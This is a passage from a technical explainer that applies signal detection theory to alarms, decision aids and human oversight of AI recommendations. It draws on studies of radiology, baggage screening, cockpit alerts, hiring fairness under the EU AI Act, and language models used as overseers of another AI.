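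If the criterion has moved, the hospital should compare it with the best criterion for the job before trying to reset it, because the monitor may have started the watch reporting too readily and then settled at about the right level. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies in which people at first reported more signals than there were, then reduced their reports toward the true number. This can happen when training contains far more errors than the job does. Practice at the real error rate would prevent some of the shift.

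## Adding an alarm or a decision aid

A hospital whose radiologists miss brain bleeds could install software that examines the same scans and sounds an alarm when it finds bleeding. The radiologist and the software look for the same thing, so the signal is now the bleeding itself, not an error by the software. A hit is a report of a real bleed, and a false alarm is a report of bleeding when there is none. The radiologist and the software are two detectors, each with its own d′ and criterion. The best final decisions may require settings that neither would use alone.

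### Setting the alarm's threshold

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the alarm itself the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that a different threshold is best for the alarm and the person together. That threshold depends on how the person responds to alarms and how much other work she has.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans show bleeding, and a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 20. The alarm and the radiologist each have a d′ of 2, and their mistakes are independent. The radiologist looks only at scans that set off the alarm and uses the best criterion for those scans. The table compares the threshold that would be best if the alarm worked alone (c = 0.80) with a neutral one (c = 0).

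| Alarm's c | Alarms | Total cost if every alarm counts as a report | Total cost if she checks every alarm | Total cost if she has time for only 414 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 414 | 1,197 | 1,027 | 1,027 |
| 0 | 1,655 | 1,888 | 833 | 1,708 |

If she checks every alarm, the neutral threshold is better, because she can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a bleed that the alarm missed. But if she has time to check only a quarter of the alarms, the neutral threshold is much worse, because most of the bleeds it catches go unchecked. A supplier therefore can't choose the threshold well from the alarm's own hit and false-alarm rates alone.

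### Resetting the criterion after each message

A radiologist who looks at every scan can do better by using a different criterion after an alarm than after silence. Bleeding is more likely after an alarm, so she should need less evidence of her own to report it than she would after silence.

Let Hₐ and Fₐ be the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. By Bayes' theorem, the odds against a signal after each message are

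after an alarm: [P(no signal) / P(signal)] × Fₐ / Hₐ

after silence: [P(no signal) / P(signal)] × (1 − Fₐ) / (1 − Hₐ).

If misses and false alarms have equal costs, the operator's best β is the odds against a signal given the aid's message. Otherwise, she multiplies those odds by the same cost ratio she would use without an aid. Her best c is ln β divided by her own d′. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this contingent criterion model in 1985.

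Suppose the aid has a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold, so Hₐ is .933 and Fₐ is .067. The radiologist has a d′ of 2, half the scans show bleeding, and the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. After an alarm, the odds against bleeding are .067/.933, or .072, so her best c is ln .072 divided by 2, or −1.32. After silence it is +1.32. If only 1% of scans showed bleeding and a miss were 20 times as serious as a false alarm, the two values would rise to −0.52 and +2.12 but would still be 2.64 apart.

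Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the ideal difference in ln β depends only on how diagnostic the aid is. The base rate and the costs move both criteria together. A person with a lower d′ needs a larger difference in c because her own evidence is less informative.

The final hit rate is an average of her hit rates after the two messages, weighted by how often a signal produces each one:

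H = Hₐ × H(after alarm) + (1 − Hₐ) × H(after silence)

F = Fₐ × F(after alarm) + (1 − Fₐ) × F(after silence).

When the scans are evenly split, she reports 99% of the bleeds that set off the alarm and 38% of those that don't, so H is .95. F is .05, and the pair's d′ is 3.27. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the same calculation for any aid.

### Other ways to combine two judgments

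Many organizations use simpler rules. They may act if either detector reports a signal, act only if both do, or leave the decision to the more sensitive detector. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's performance with that of rules like these. The table applies the rules to the same radiologist and aid, both with neutral criteria, when half the scans show bleeding.

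| Rule | H | F | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | .84 | .16 | 2.00 | 84% |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | .89 | .11 | 2.42 | 89% |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | .93 | .07 | 2.90 | 93% |
| Defer to the better detector (the aid) | .93 | .07 | 3.00 | 93% |
| Report only if both agree | .79 | .01 | 3.09 | 89% |
| Report if either does | .99 | .21 | 3.09 | 89% |
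| Ideal contingent criterion | .95 | .05 | 3.27 | 95% |
| Optimal weighting | .96 | .04 | 3.61 | 96% |

The "either" and "both" rules produce as many mistakes as the coin toss here, although their d′ is much higher. Nearly all the mistakes are false alarms under the "either" rule and misses under the "both" rule. These rules are useful when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

Optimal weighting needs more from the aid than a yes or no. The aid must share the strength of its evidence, which the person then averages with her own. If both sets of evidence have a standard deviation of 1 and get weights wₕ and wₐ, the means of the combined distributions are wₕd′ₕ + wₐd′ₐ apart, and the standard deviation is √(wₕ² + wₐ²). Sensitivity is highest when each weight is proportional to that detector's d′, which gives

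d′ = √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ²).

For the radiologist and the aid, this is √(4 + 9), or 3.61. The benchmark draws on *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994), which derived theorems for the best possible performance of a group. Equal weights would give (2 + 3)/√2, or 3.54, so the exact weights matter little here. The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's paper omits the squares, which would put the pair at 2.24, below the aid alone. It also has a minus sign where the formula for c needs a plus.

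A yes-or-no aid cannot reach this ceiling, because it discards the difference between strong and weak evidence. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result for such an aid, with its threshold also set to suit the pair, and found that it is roughly

d′ = √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3d′ₕd′ₐ).

Combining a person with an aid improves most on the better of the two when they are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 1, their combined d′ can reach about 1.3. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid only 0.5, the combined d′ can reach about 1.08. If the aid instead has a d′ of 2, the combined d′ can reach about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

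Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when the person gives the aid the wrong weight. Trusting a weak aid too much can make the pair perform worse than the person alone, while ignoring it reduces performance only slightly. With a strong aid, the danger is trusting it too little, which can make the pair perform worse than the aid alone.

### Two human reviewers

The same rules apply when the second detector is another person. Suppose two radiologists each have a d′ of 1.7 and make independent mistakes. Working alone at a false-alarm rate of .20, each catches 80% of bleeds. If the hospital acts when either reports bleeding, together they can catch 89% at the same overall false-alarm rate, but each must become stricter and raise false alarms on only 11% of healthy scans. They can also catch 89% if the hospital requires both to agree, but then each must become more liberal and flag 45%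 of healthy scans. The readers therefore can't choose a sensible criterion unless the hospital tells them how it will combine their judgments.

With larger groups, the hospital also has to decide how many votes are needed for a report. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* describes an experiment in which groups of five or seven people looked at noisy displays and voted on whether a signal was present. As the theory predicted, the groups did best with a simple majority and worse as the required majority rose. If three radiologists each had a d′ of 1.7, made independent mistakes and used neutral criteria, their simple-majority decisions would have a d′ of 2.54.

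### How well people use an aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to these benchmarks. Across three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images made of random dots contained more orange or more blue. The task was hard because each pixel had a 52% chance of being the dominant color. Unaided d′ was about 2. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. The experimenters told participants the aid was right 93% of the time. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. In the third, people earned or lost points for each answer.

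The aid raised d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, or 0.54 overall (95% interval 0.40 to 0.67). The overall gain was 1.00 less than optimal weighting would have produced, 0.69 less than the ideal contingent criterion would have, and 0.29 less than deferring to the better detector would have. In the first experiment, the average of the miss and false-alarm rates fell from 16% to 10% with the aid, but always copying the aid would have reduced it to 7%.

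People moved their criterion, c, in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. On average, c was −0.54 after the aid reported a signal and +0.60 after it did not, compared with ideal values of −1.19 and +1.19. People also adjust their criterion too little when signals are rare in unaided tasks.

Shifting the criterion too little may not account for the whole loss. For a person with a d′ of 2, criteria of −0.54 and +0.60 would give the person and aid together a d′ of about 2.9, but the observed gain implies about 2.5. People's criteria may have varied widely around those averages, or people may also have used the aid inefficiently in some other way.

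People may sometimes just do what the aid suggests. Under the contingent criterion model, a person overrides the aid when her own evidence is strong. If she instead defers on a fixed share of disagreements, the strength of her evidence doesn't affect whether she defers. The two accounts fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data almost equally well, but the researchers preferred the sluggish criterion because the deference account required people to differ so much that every rate of deference from 0 to 100% was about equally common.

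Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared the two accounts again in two experiments. People used numerical readings to decide whether a signal was present, and the task was easier for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people randomly chose, on each trial, whether to use a contingent criterion or defer to the aid. Sluggish shifts therefore seem to explain only part of the loss. Explaining the odds after each message might help with sluggish shifts, but it would do less for people who ignore their own evidence on some trials.

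The loss was larger in a more realistic task. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports three experiments in which people looked for a knife in colored X-rays of bags, with and without a 93%-reliable aid. The experiments varied when the advice arrived, how certain people were about the target's appearance and how often targets occurred. In all three, performance was closest to what the coin-toss rule predicts. For the radiologist and aid in the table, that rule gives a d′ of 2.42, well below the aid's own 3.00.

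People seem to make better use of help from another person than of help from an automated aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) found that teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people, even though the aid had a d′ of 3.

### Better aids, larger losses

Improving the aid does not solve this problem. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) describes a study with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People performed better with the two more reliable aids, but their use of the 60% aid was closest to ideal. This is because a nearly useless aid deserves almost no weight, so a person who underuses every aid will happen to give that one the right weight.

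The calculation below shows how much a person with a d′ of 2 could gain from each aid, assuming that the aids have no response bias and that half the cases contain a signal.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid's d′ | Best d′ with a contingent criterion | Loss if she ignores the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| 85% | 2.07 | 2.64 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 3.50 | 3.66 | 1.66 |

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 127 people. They fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when their own task was hardest, the conditions in which they most needed to rely on it. A hospital that replaces an 85%-accurate aid with a 96%-accurate one should therefore expect some improvement, but should not assume that its staff will get the full benefit.

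### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

Users depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means trusting that all is well when it is silent. A person can show one without the other. For example, she might ignore most alarms from a system that seldom misses anything, yet feel free to do other work while it is silent.

With a contingent criterion, high compliance means a low c after an alarm, and high reliance means a high c after silence. Compliance and reliance can also change how much a person looks at the scans. Someone who relies on silence may stop examining them, which would look like a loss of sensitivity on silent cases.

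False alarms tend to reduce compliance, while missed events tend to reduce reliance. The reduced compliance is known as the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly to an alarm, or ignore it, because it has often been wrong. The risk is greatest when events are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value.

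Some loss of compliance is reasonable when an alarm gives more false alarms. If its false-alarm rate doubles and its hit rate stays the same, the odds against an event after an alarm also double. A person with a d′ of 2 should raise her c by ln 2 divided by 2, or 0.35. The cry-wolf effect does harm when she raises it by more than that or stops looking. To distinguish a reasonable loss of compliance from a harmful one, a tester needs to calculate c after alarms and compare it with the ideal value.

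It is also uncertain whether an alarm's false alarms hurt performance more than its misses do. Several studies have suggested that they do, but Bartlett found no evidence of this in simulated baggage screening with a 95%-reliable aid. The experiments varied both the aid's bias and the person's.

### A cockpit alarm that favored false alerts

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied the trade-off with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a task resembling flight control, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds. An alert warned of these conflicts and was right about 75% of the time.

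Twelve pilots used an alert with 10 misses and 10 false alerts per 80 aircraft. In a second experiment, 12 other pilots used one with 4 misses and 16 false alerts.

| | Equal misses and false alerts | Mostly false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert's own d′ (two-level version) | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Pilots' d′ with the alert | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

Pilots with the second alert detected conflicts much more accurately and also flew better. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better flying to greater reliance on the alert. Because it missed fewer conflicts, the pilots could spend less time watching the traffic display.

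The evidence on compliance is less clear. Pilots responded about a second later in some conditions, and from this Wickens and Colcombe conclude that more false alerts reduced compliance. However, when they analyzed responses to correct alerts separately, they found that compliance with the two-level alert was higher in the second experiment. A delay could also have helped accuracy, since a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer.

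The change in threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Even if a pilot weights the alert and their own evidence optimally, and the two make independent mistakes, an alert with a d′ of 1.54 can raise the pilot's d′ to 3.38 only if it is at least 3.0 without the alert. The pilots in the first experiment reached only 1.89 with an alert's help. The second group may have been more able, or may have gained better evidence by waiting. Wickens and Colcombe say the size of the improvement remains unexplained.

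They recommend a threshold that favors false alerts over misses, but warn against applying the result where events are very rare. About half of the aircraft in the experiments were on course for a conflict, so roughly 70% of the second system's alerts were correct. If only 1% of aircraft were in conflict, only about 2% of alerts would be correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates. Pilots might then stop responding to alerts, and the interruptions could outweigh the benefit of fewer misses.

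### Graded alarms

A designer can make the alarm report a confidence level instead of choosing one threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared two-level and four-level alarms for subway baggage. The table shows the expected messages from the 90%-reliable version for 100 bags, 30 of which contain a forbidden item.

| Message | Bags with an item | Bags without one | Odds of an item |
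|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level: "Danger" | 27 | 7 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Two-level: "Safe" | 3 | 63 | 1 to 21 |
| Four-level: "Danger" | 24 | 3 | 8 to 1 |
| Four-level: "Warning" | 3 | 4 | 1 to 1.3 |
| Four-level: "Possible safe" | 2 | 7 | 1 to 3.5 |
| Four-level: "Safe" | 1 | 56 | 1 to 56 |

The two-level aid's "Danger" message covers both bags that almost certainly contain an item and bags that probably don't. A screener who used a separate criterion for each of the four messages should therefore do better.

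In practice, graded alarms have had mixed results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while monitoring a numerical display, and found that graded alarms could improve how they divided their attention without necessarily adding to the load. Bartlett and McCarley list that study and five others in which graded alarms helped, and two in which they did not. In one of those two, by Wickens and Colcombe, a three-level alert brought no general benefit and increased tracking error in the first experiment.

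Bartlett and McCarley's participants appeared to ignore the aid's strength ratings. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 with ratings and 0.55 without them, a difference well within what chance could produce. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) then showed the aid's confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, words, or words with a visual scale. Performance was similar with all five formats.

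In Zhou's experiment, the two alarms differed reliably only when the aid was 90% reliable, and in that case the two-level alarm was better. With the four-level alarm, people's average d′ was 1.87, below the aid's 2.56. But the study had only 18 students, six at each level of reliability, so it is weak evidence against graded alarms.

Graded alarms seem most promising when a person has other work to do and needs to know which alarms can wait. The better-controlled experiments give little reason to expect a gain when a person judges one case at a time. A simple instruction might help more than another format. Bartlett and McCarley suggest telling people to accept the aid's answer when its rating is high and otherwise use their own, which requires no calculation.

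### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

All the gains calculated so far assume that the person and the aid make independent mistakes. If both examine the same blurred scan, both may miss the same bleed. Let r be the correlation between the noise in the person's evidence and the noise in the aid's, among cases of the same kind. With the best weights, the sensitivity of the pair becomes

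d′ = √[(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 2r d′ₕd′ₐ) / (1 − r²)].

| r | Radiologist (2.0) and aid (3.0) | Two radiologists (1.7 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.61 | 2.40 |
| .25 | 3.27 | 2.15 |
| .50 | 3.06 | 1.96 |

When the radiologist's mistakes and the aid's have a correlation of .50, she adds only 0.06 to the sensitivity the aid could achieve alone, and at .67 she adds nothing. The aid's evidence should count 1.5 times as much as hers if their mistakes are independent, but four times as much at a correlation of .50. A weaker detector that shares the stronger one's mistakes adds little new information, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

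Elvers and ElRif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who monitored a system alongside an automated alarm. The person and the alarm received information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. The sensitivity of the whole system fell as the information became more dependent. But shared mistakes cannot explain the losses in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, because the computer drew the aid's evidence at random, independently of how each image looked.

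A hospital can check for shared mistakes by having the person and the aid judge the same scans separately. If each misses 20% of bleeds independently, about 4% of bleeds should be missed by both. If 12% are missed by both, the person and the aid tend to miss the same bleeds. The same comparison works for false alarms on healthy scans. Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, since two good detectors will usually agree because both are right.

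This kind of aid is more useful if it draws on information the person doesn't have. Software that uses a patient's blood results or earlier scans may add more than a slightly more accurate program that reads the same image.

### Testing the pair

Before installing an aid, the hospital should measure the performance of the person alone, the aid alone and the two together. If the two together do worse than the aid alone, the person is overriding good advice too often. If they do worse than the person alone, the person is giving a weak aid too much weight or is distracted by the alarms. Meyer and Kuchar argue that an aid should improve detection or bring another benefit that its designers can specify, such as a lighter workload.

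The tester should also record the aid's message on every case and calculate H, F and c separately after alarms and after silence. A good aid rarely misses events, so this takes many cases. If the aid catches 93% of events, a test needs about 750 events to include 50 that the aid misses. Adding misses would shorten the test, but it would make the aid less reliable than the one used at work, and participants might learn to rely on it less.

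## Measuring people who check AI recommendations

A radiologist who uses an alarm makes her own diagnosis with the software's help. In many newer jobs, an AI recommends a decision and a person has to stop wrong recommendations from taking effect. The signal in these jobs is again a mistake by the AI. Langer and colleagues argue that reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs, is crucial to effective oversight.

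Signal detection theory suggests which features of the task, the system and the person should affect sensitivity (d′) and which should affect response bias (c). Anything that makes errors easier to tell from sound outputs should raise d′, such as knowledge of the subject, more time per case or a display of the data behind each output. A supplier's claim of 96% accuracy should change c, as should anything else that affects how common errors seem. So should changes in the consequences of reporting or missing an error, such as a manager who complains about delays or personal liability for missed errors.

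### Unfairness that no single case shows

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, unfairness may appear only across many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss an example that Langer and colleagues also use. The supplier of a hiring system promises that it will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. An overseer sees the system invite three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the rule, but the overseer could not have seen this from any single rejection.

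Twenty applicants are also too few to show much. If a fair system invited 35% of each group on average, chance alone would put the women's rate below 80% of the men's in about 36% of such batches. Now suppose an unfair system invites 30% of women and 40% of men on average. With n applicants from each group, the best d′ an overseer could achieve from the invitation rates is about

d′ = 0.10 / √(2 × .35 × .65 / n).

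This gives 0.47 for 10 applicants from each group, 1.5 for 100 and 4.7 for 1,000. An overseer who reviews small batches will therefore miss much of the unfairness, no matter how careful she is. Running totals would help her more than being told to be vigilant.

Even with enough data, she might see the two rates and still consider the process fair. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition, so the supplier's 80% rule does not settle the matter.

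### Five interfaces for a word puzzle

Benk and Miller tested whether the design of an AI interface changes people's sensitivity or criterion. Their 290 participants looked for themes in word puzzles, so the signal was a theme, not an AI error. One group worked without AI, and the other four used different interfaces. GPT-4 had produced the AI's answers in advance, and 70% were right. Each person judged ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

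| Interface | Difference in c from the group without AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in d′ or accuracy. Benk and Miller call the shift in c a "hidden bias" because comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed it. People decided faster with a recommendation alone (28.9 seconds on average) than with exploration tools and no recommendation (48.5 seconds).

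The statistical model's baseline c was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The recommendations lowered c, moving people closer to neutral. This would be an improvement if half the puzzles contained the theme and both kinds of mistake were equally serious.

Ten puzzles per phase are enough to show a shift in a group's average, but they reveal very little about any one person. If five of the ten contain the theme, one extra "yes" lowers a person's c by 0.21 to 0.35 with the log-linear correction. The reported shifts therefore amount to about one more "yes" per person in ten puzzles.

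The evidence that d′ stayed the same is weaker. The standard error of each difference was 0.06 for c and probably near 0.12 for d′, because d′ is twice as uncertain as c in a given test. The study would usually have missed a real loss of 0.2 in d′, and the 0.19 shift in c would not have been significant if it had occurred in d′.

Another possible explanation is that people kept their own standard of evidence but occasionally copied the AI. For example, if the AI has a hit rate of .70 and a false-alarm rate of .30, someone with a d′ of 1 and a c of 1.16 who copies it on one puzzle in five will end up with a c of 0.85 and a d′ of 0.89. Copying could therefore produce a shift almost as large as the largest in the table, with a loss of sensitivity too small for the study to detect. Benk and Miller report c for all recommendations together. Separate values after "theme" and "no theme" recommendations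 would show how closely people's answers followed the AI's.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. This result suggests that people with more and less knowledge had similar criteria on average. To show that they were equally susceptible, the study would have to compare how far recommendations moved c in each group.

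Researchers could rescore the same answers with the AI's errors as the signal, but an AI that is 70% accurate makes only about three errors in ten puzzles. With three errors, each person's hit rate could only be 0, .33, .67 or 1.

### When accepting more advice helps

Berger and colleagues built a model for people who first form their own judgment and then see the AI's. In their model the signal is correct advice, so d′ measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and a positive c means that they are reluctant to accept it. The model assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with them, so only disagreements matter. The share of correct final decisions is

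accuracy = A + R × H + W × (1 − F).

A is the share of cases where the person and the AI are both right at first, R the share where only the AI is right, and W the share where only the person is right. H and F are the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice after disagreeing with the AI. If all mistakes are equally serious, the best β is W/R and the best c is ln(W/R) divided by d′. A person should therefore be neutral if she and the AI are equally accurate, more ready to accept advice if the AI is more accurate, and less ready if it is less accurate.

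Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The participants included dermatologists judging skin lesions, endoscopists judging growths in the colon, and members of the public judging news headlines and deepfake videos. On average, A was about 56%, R was 21% and W was 13%. The table combines these averages with different ways of handling a disagreement.

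| What happens in a disagreement | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person never accepts advice | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| People decide as they did in the studies (d′ = 0.43, c = 0.63) | 34% | 20% | 74% |
| Same d′, neutral criterion | 58% | 42% | 76% |
| The person always accepts advice | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Same d′, best criterion (c = −1.12) | 91% | 82% | 77% |
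| d′ of 1, best criterion (c = −0.48) | 84% | 49% | 80% |

People would have made more correct decisions by accepting more advice, but with a d′ of 0.43, even the best criterion would barely have improved on copying the AI. To do much better than the AI, they would have needed to be better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The best strategy also varied between tasks. In one dataset, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with about 51% accuracy, compared with 87% for the AI, so they could have done much better just by accepting more of its advice. With book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. People's criterion was already close to neutral on this task, so only better discrimination would have helped them much.

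*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, asks how often doctors who are right 80% of the time could recognize the mistakes of a tool that is right 90% of the time. We can use the model to calculate this if the doctors' mistakes are independent of the tool's. Doctors with a neutral criterion would need a d′ of 1.0 just to match the tool working alone, which is more than twice the average in these datasets.

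### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this arrangement by combining judgments that people had made without AI. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall, but required a second person's judgment in 22–49% of cases.

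When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. Treating these as rates of accepting advice gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. The second person was therefore hardly better than people who saw the AI's advice at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but sided with it much more often. To explain why advice did worse, Berger and colleagues stress people's poor discrimination. On these averages, however, most of the difference comes from people's reluctance to accept advice, although the tasks varied widely and the pattern could be different in some of them.

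The independent arrangement is also worse at stopping the AI's errors, because the second person sides with the AI more often even when it is wrong. The arrangement still did better overall because the AI was usually right. But the advice arrangement would be better if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than about two or three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

### Human studies with half of the measures missing

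Many studies of oversight do not report both hits and false alarms. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, for example, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for schoolwork that deserved either 8 or 2. The teachers had a list showing which of the work's five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave corrected marks that were 22% further from the fair one than those who believed it came from a colleague. When the mark was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference.

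Since the evidence was identical and easy to read, the label probably affected the teachers' willingness to overrule the mark more than their ability to see the error. But every mark was wrong, so the study could not show how often teachers would have changed a fair one.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students an AI for classifying heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this did not help. In the last ten cases, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

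The study reports accuracy rather than hit and false-alarm rates, but its design allows a partial reconstruction of these rates. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the 58% accuracy is the hit rate for AI errors. In the first block one recommendation in ten was wrong, and people were right 81% of the time. They must therefore have overruled between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how many people caught the single error. If their criterion had stayed the same throughout, these rates would imply a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.5. But people's trust in the AI fell during the study, so their criterion may have moved.

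Only 12.5% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. These figures also have no false-alarm rate to compare them with, because nobody used an AI whose accuracy stayed constant. If 30% of people with a stable AI would also have reported a decline, the 37.5% would be weak evidence that participants had detected the decline.

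### AI overseers and longer accounts

Organizations also use one AI to check another. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations from another AI, with a wrong recommendation as the signal. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct version and a version that broke one of the user's requirements. The customer reviews the models saw always included one that revealed the violation. The researchers varied the account of how the first AI had reached its answer, from no account to a long one in which that AI claimed to have checked each requirement.

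The table shows the pooled results when the reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described.

| Account of the first AI's work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .99 | .39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | .99 | .50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 1.00 | .60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a special claim to have checked the broken requirement | 1.00 | .60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

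When given a thorough account, the overseers still caught nearly every error but rejected more correct work. The researchers had considered that such an account might make an overseer gullible. Rejections of correct work rose most in the three open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. One of these rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest. The two Anthropic models changed much less.

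Chen and colleagues also calculated the harm from overseers' mistakes. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, an overseer with no account would miss 7 errors and reject 195 correct answers. With a detailed account, the overseer would miss no errors but reject 300 correct answers. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the detailed account increases the total harm from 202 to 300. It is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 15 times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer.

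That threshold depends heavily on the even split. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm for the detailed account to be worthwhile. Both thresholds are imprecise because the miss rate without an account is based on about four misses in 285 judgments.

Chen and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the criterion, but when there are no misses, d′ depends on the correction for extreme rates. With ten times as many judgments and still no misses, the d′ for detailed accounts would have risen from 2.66 to about 3.3. The results are consistent with a stricter demand for proof, but a long account could also have reduced sensitivity by making correct work look more like flawed work. Using errors that are harder to detect could help separate these explanations.

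The violation was also always visible in the reviews. The experiment therefore shows that a confident account did not lead these overseers to ignore available evidence, but not whether such an account could lead them to miss an error that takes effort to find.

### Whether explanations mainly change bias

Benk and Miller's results and those of Chen and colleagues both seem to suggest that explanations change the criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d′), although neither study measured d′ well enough to rule out a moderate change. In the puzzle study, adding an explanation and uncertainty cues to a recommendation lowered c by a further 0.15. The shifts in c also had different meanings, because people in one study became more willing to report a theme, while AI overseers in the other became more willing to report an error.

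Explanations can improve sensitivity. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) tested several ways of alerting readers to slanted wording before they marked biased words themselves. Highlighting examples of biased language raised d′ in the later task. A gauge showing how much bias a text contained raised F1, a common accuracy score, but had no significant effect on d′.

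F1 combines the share of biased words that a reader marks with the share of marked words that are biased. It can rise even if the reader gets no better at telling biased words from unbiased ones. For example, if 20% of the words are biased and a reader has a sensitivity (d′) of 0.94, becoming more willing to mark words, with her criterion (c) falling from 0.8 to 0.2, would raise her F1 from about .42 to .46. The gauge may have made readers more willing to mark words, while the highlights may have taught them what biased wording looks like.

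Chen and colleagues' labels also gave useful information. When each review carried the name of the restaurant it described, the false-alarm rate of the model most prone to report errors fell from 96% to 65% with the longest account. Hit rates stayed above 94% in every condition, so the model became better at separating good work from bad, although Chen and colleagues describe the change as a shift in the criterion.

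Berger and colleagues looked at 16 conditions in which an AI explained its answer and found no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c. The claim that explanations mainly change bias is therefore too broad. An explanation that helps a person check the output, such as by pointing to the relevant part of a scan, could raise d′. A bare statement that the AI has checked its work gives the person little new evidence, so it is more likely to change how readily they accept the output. A hospital should test the particular explanation on both right and wrong outputs before relying on it.

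### What Article 14 leaves unmeasured

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on an AI's output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers may treat this as only a duty to give notice. They also warn that measures against automation bias could make people overrule sound outputs too often, an opposite bias that Article 14 does not name.

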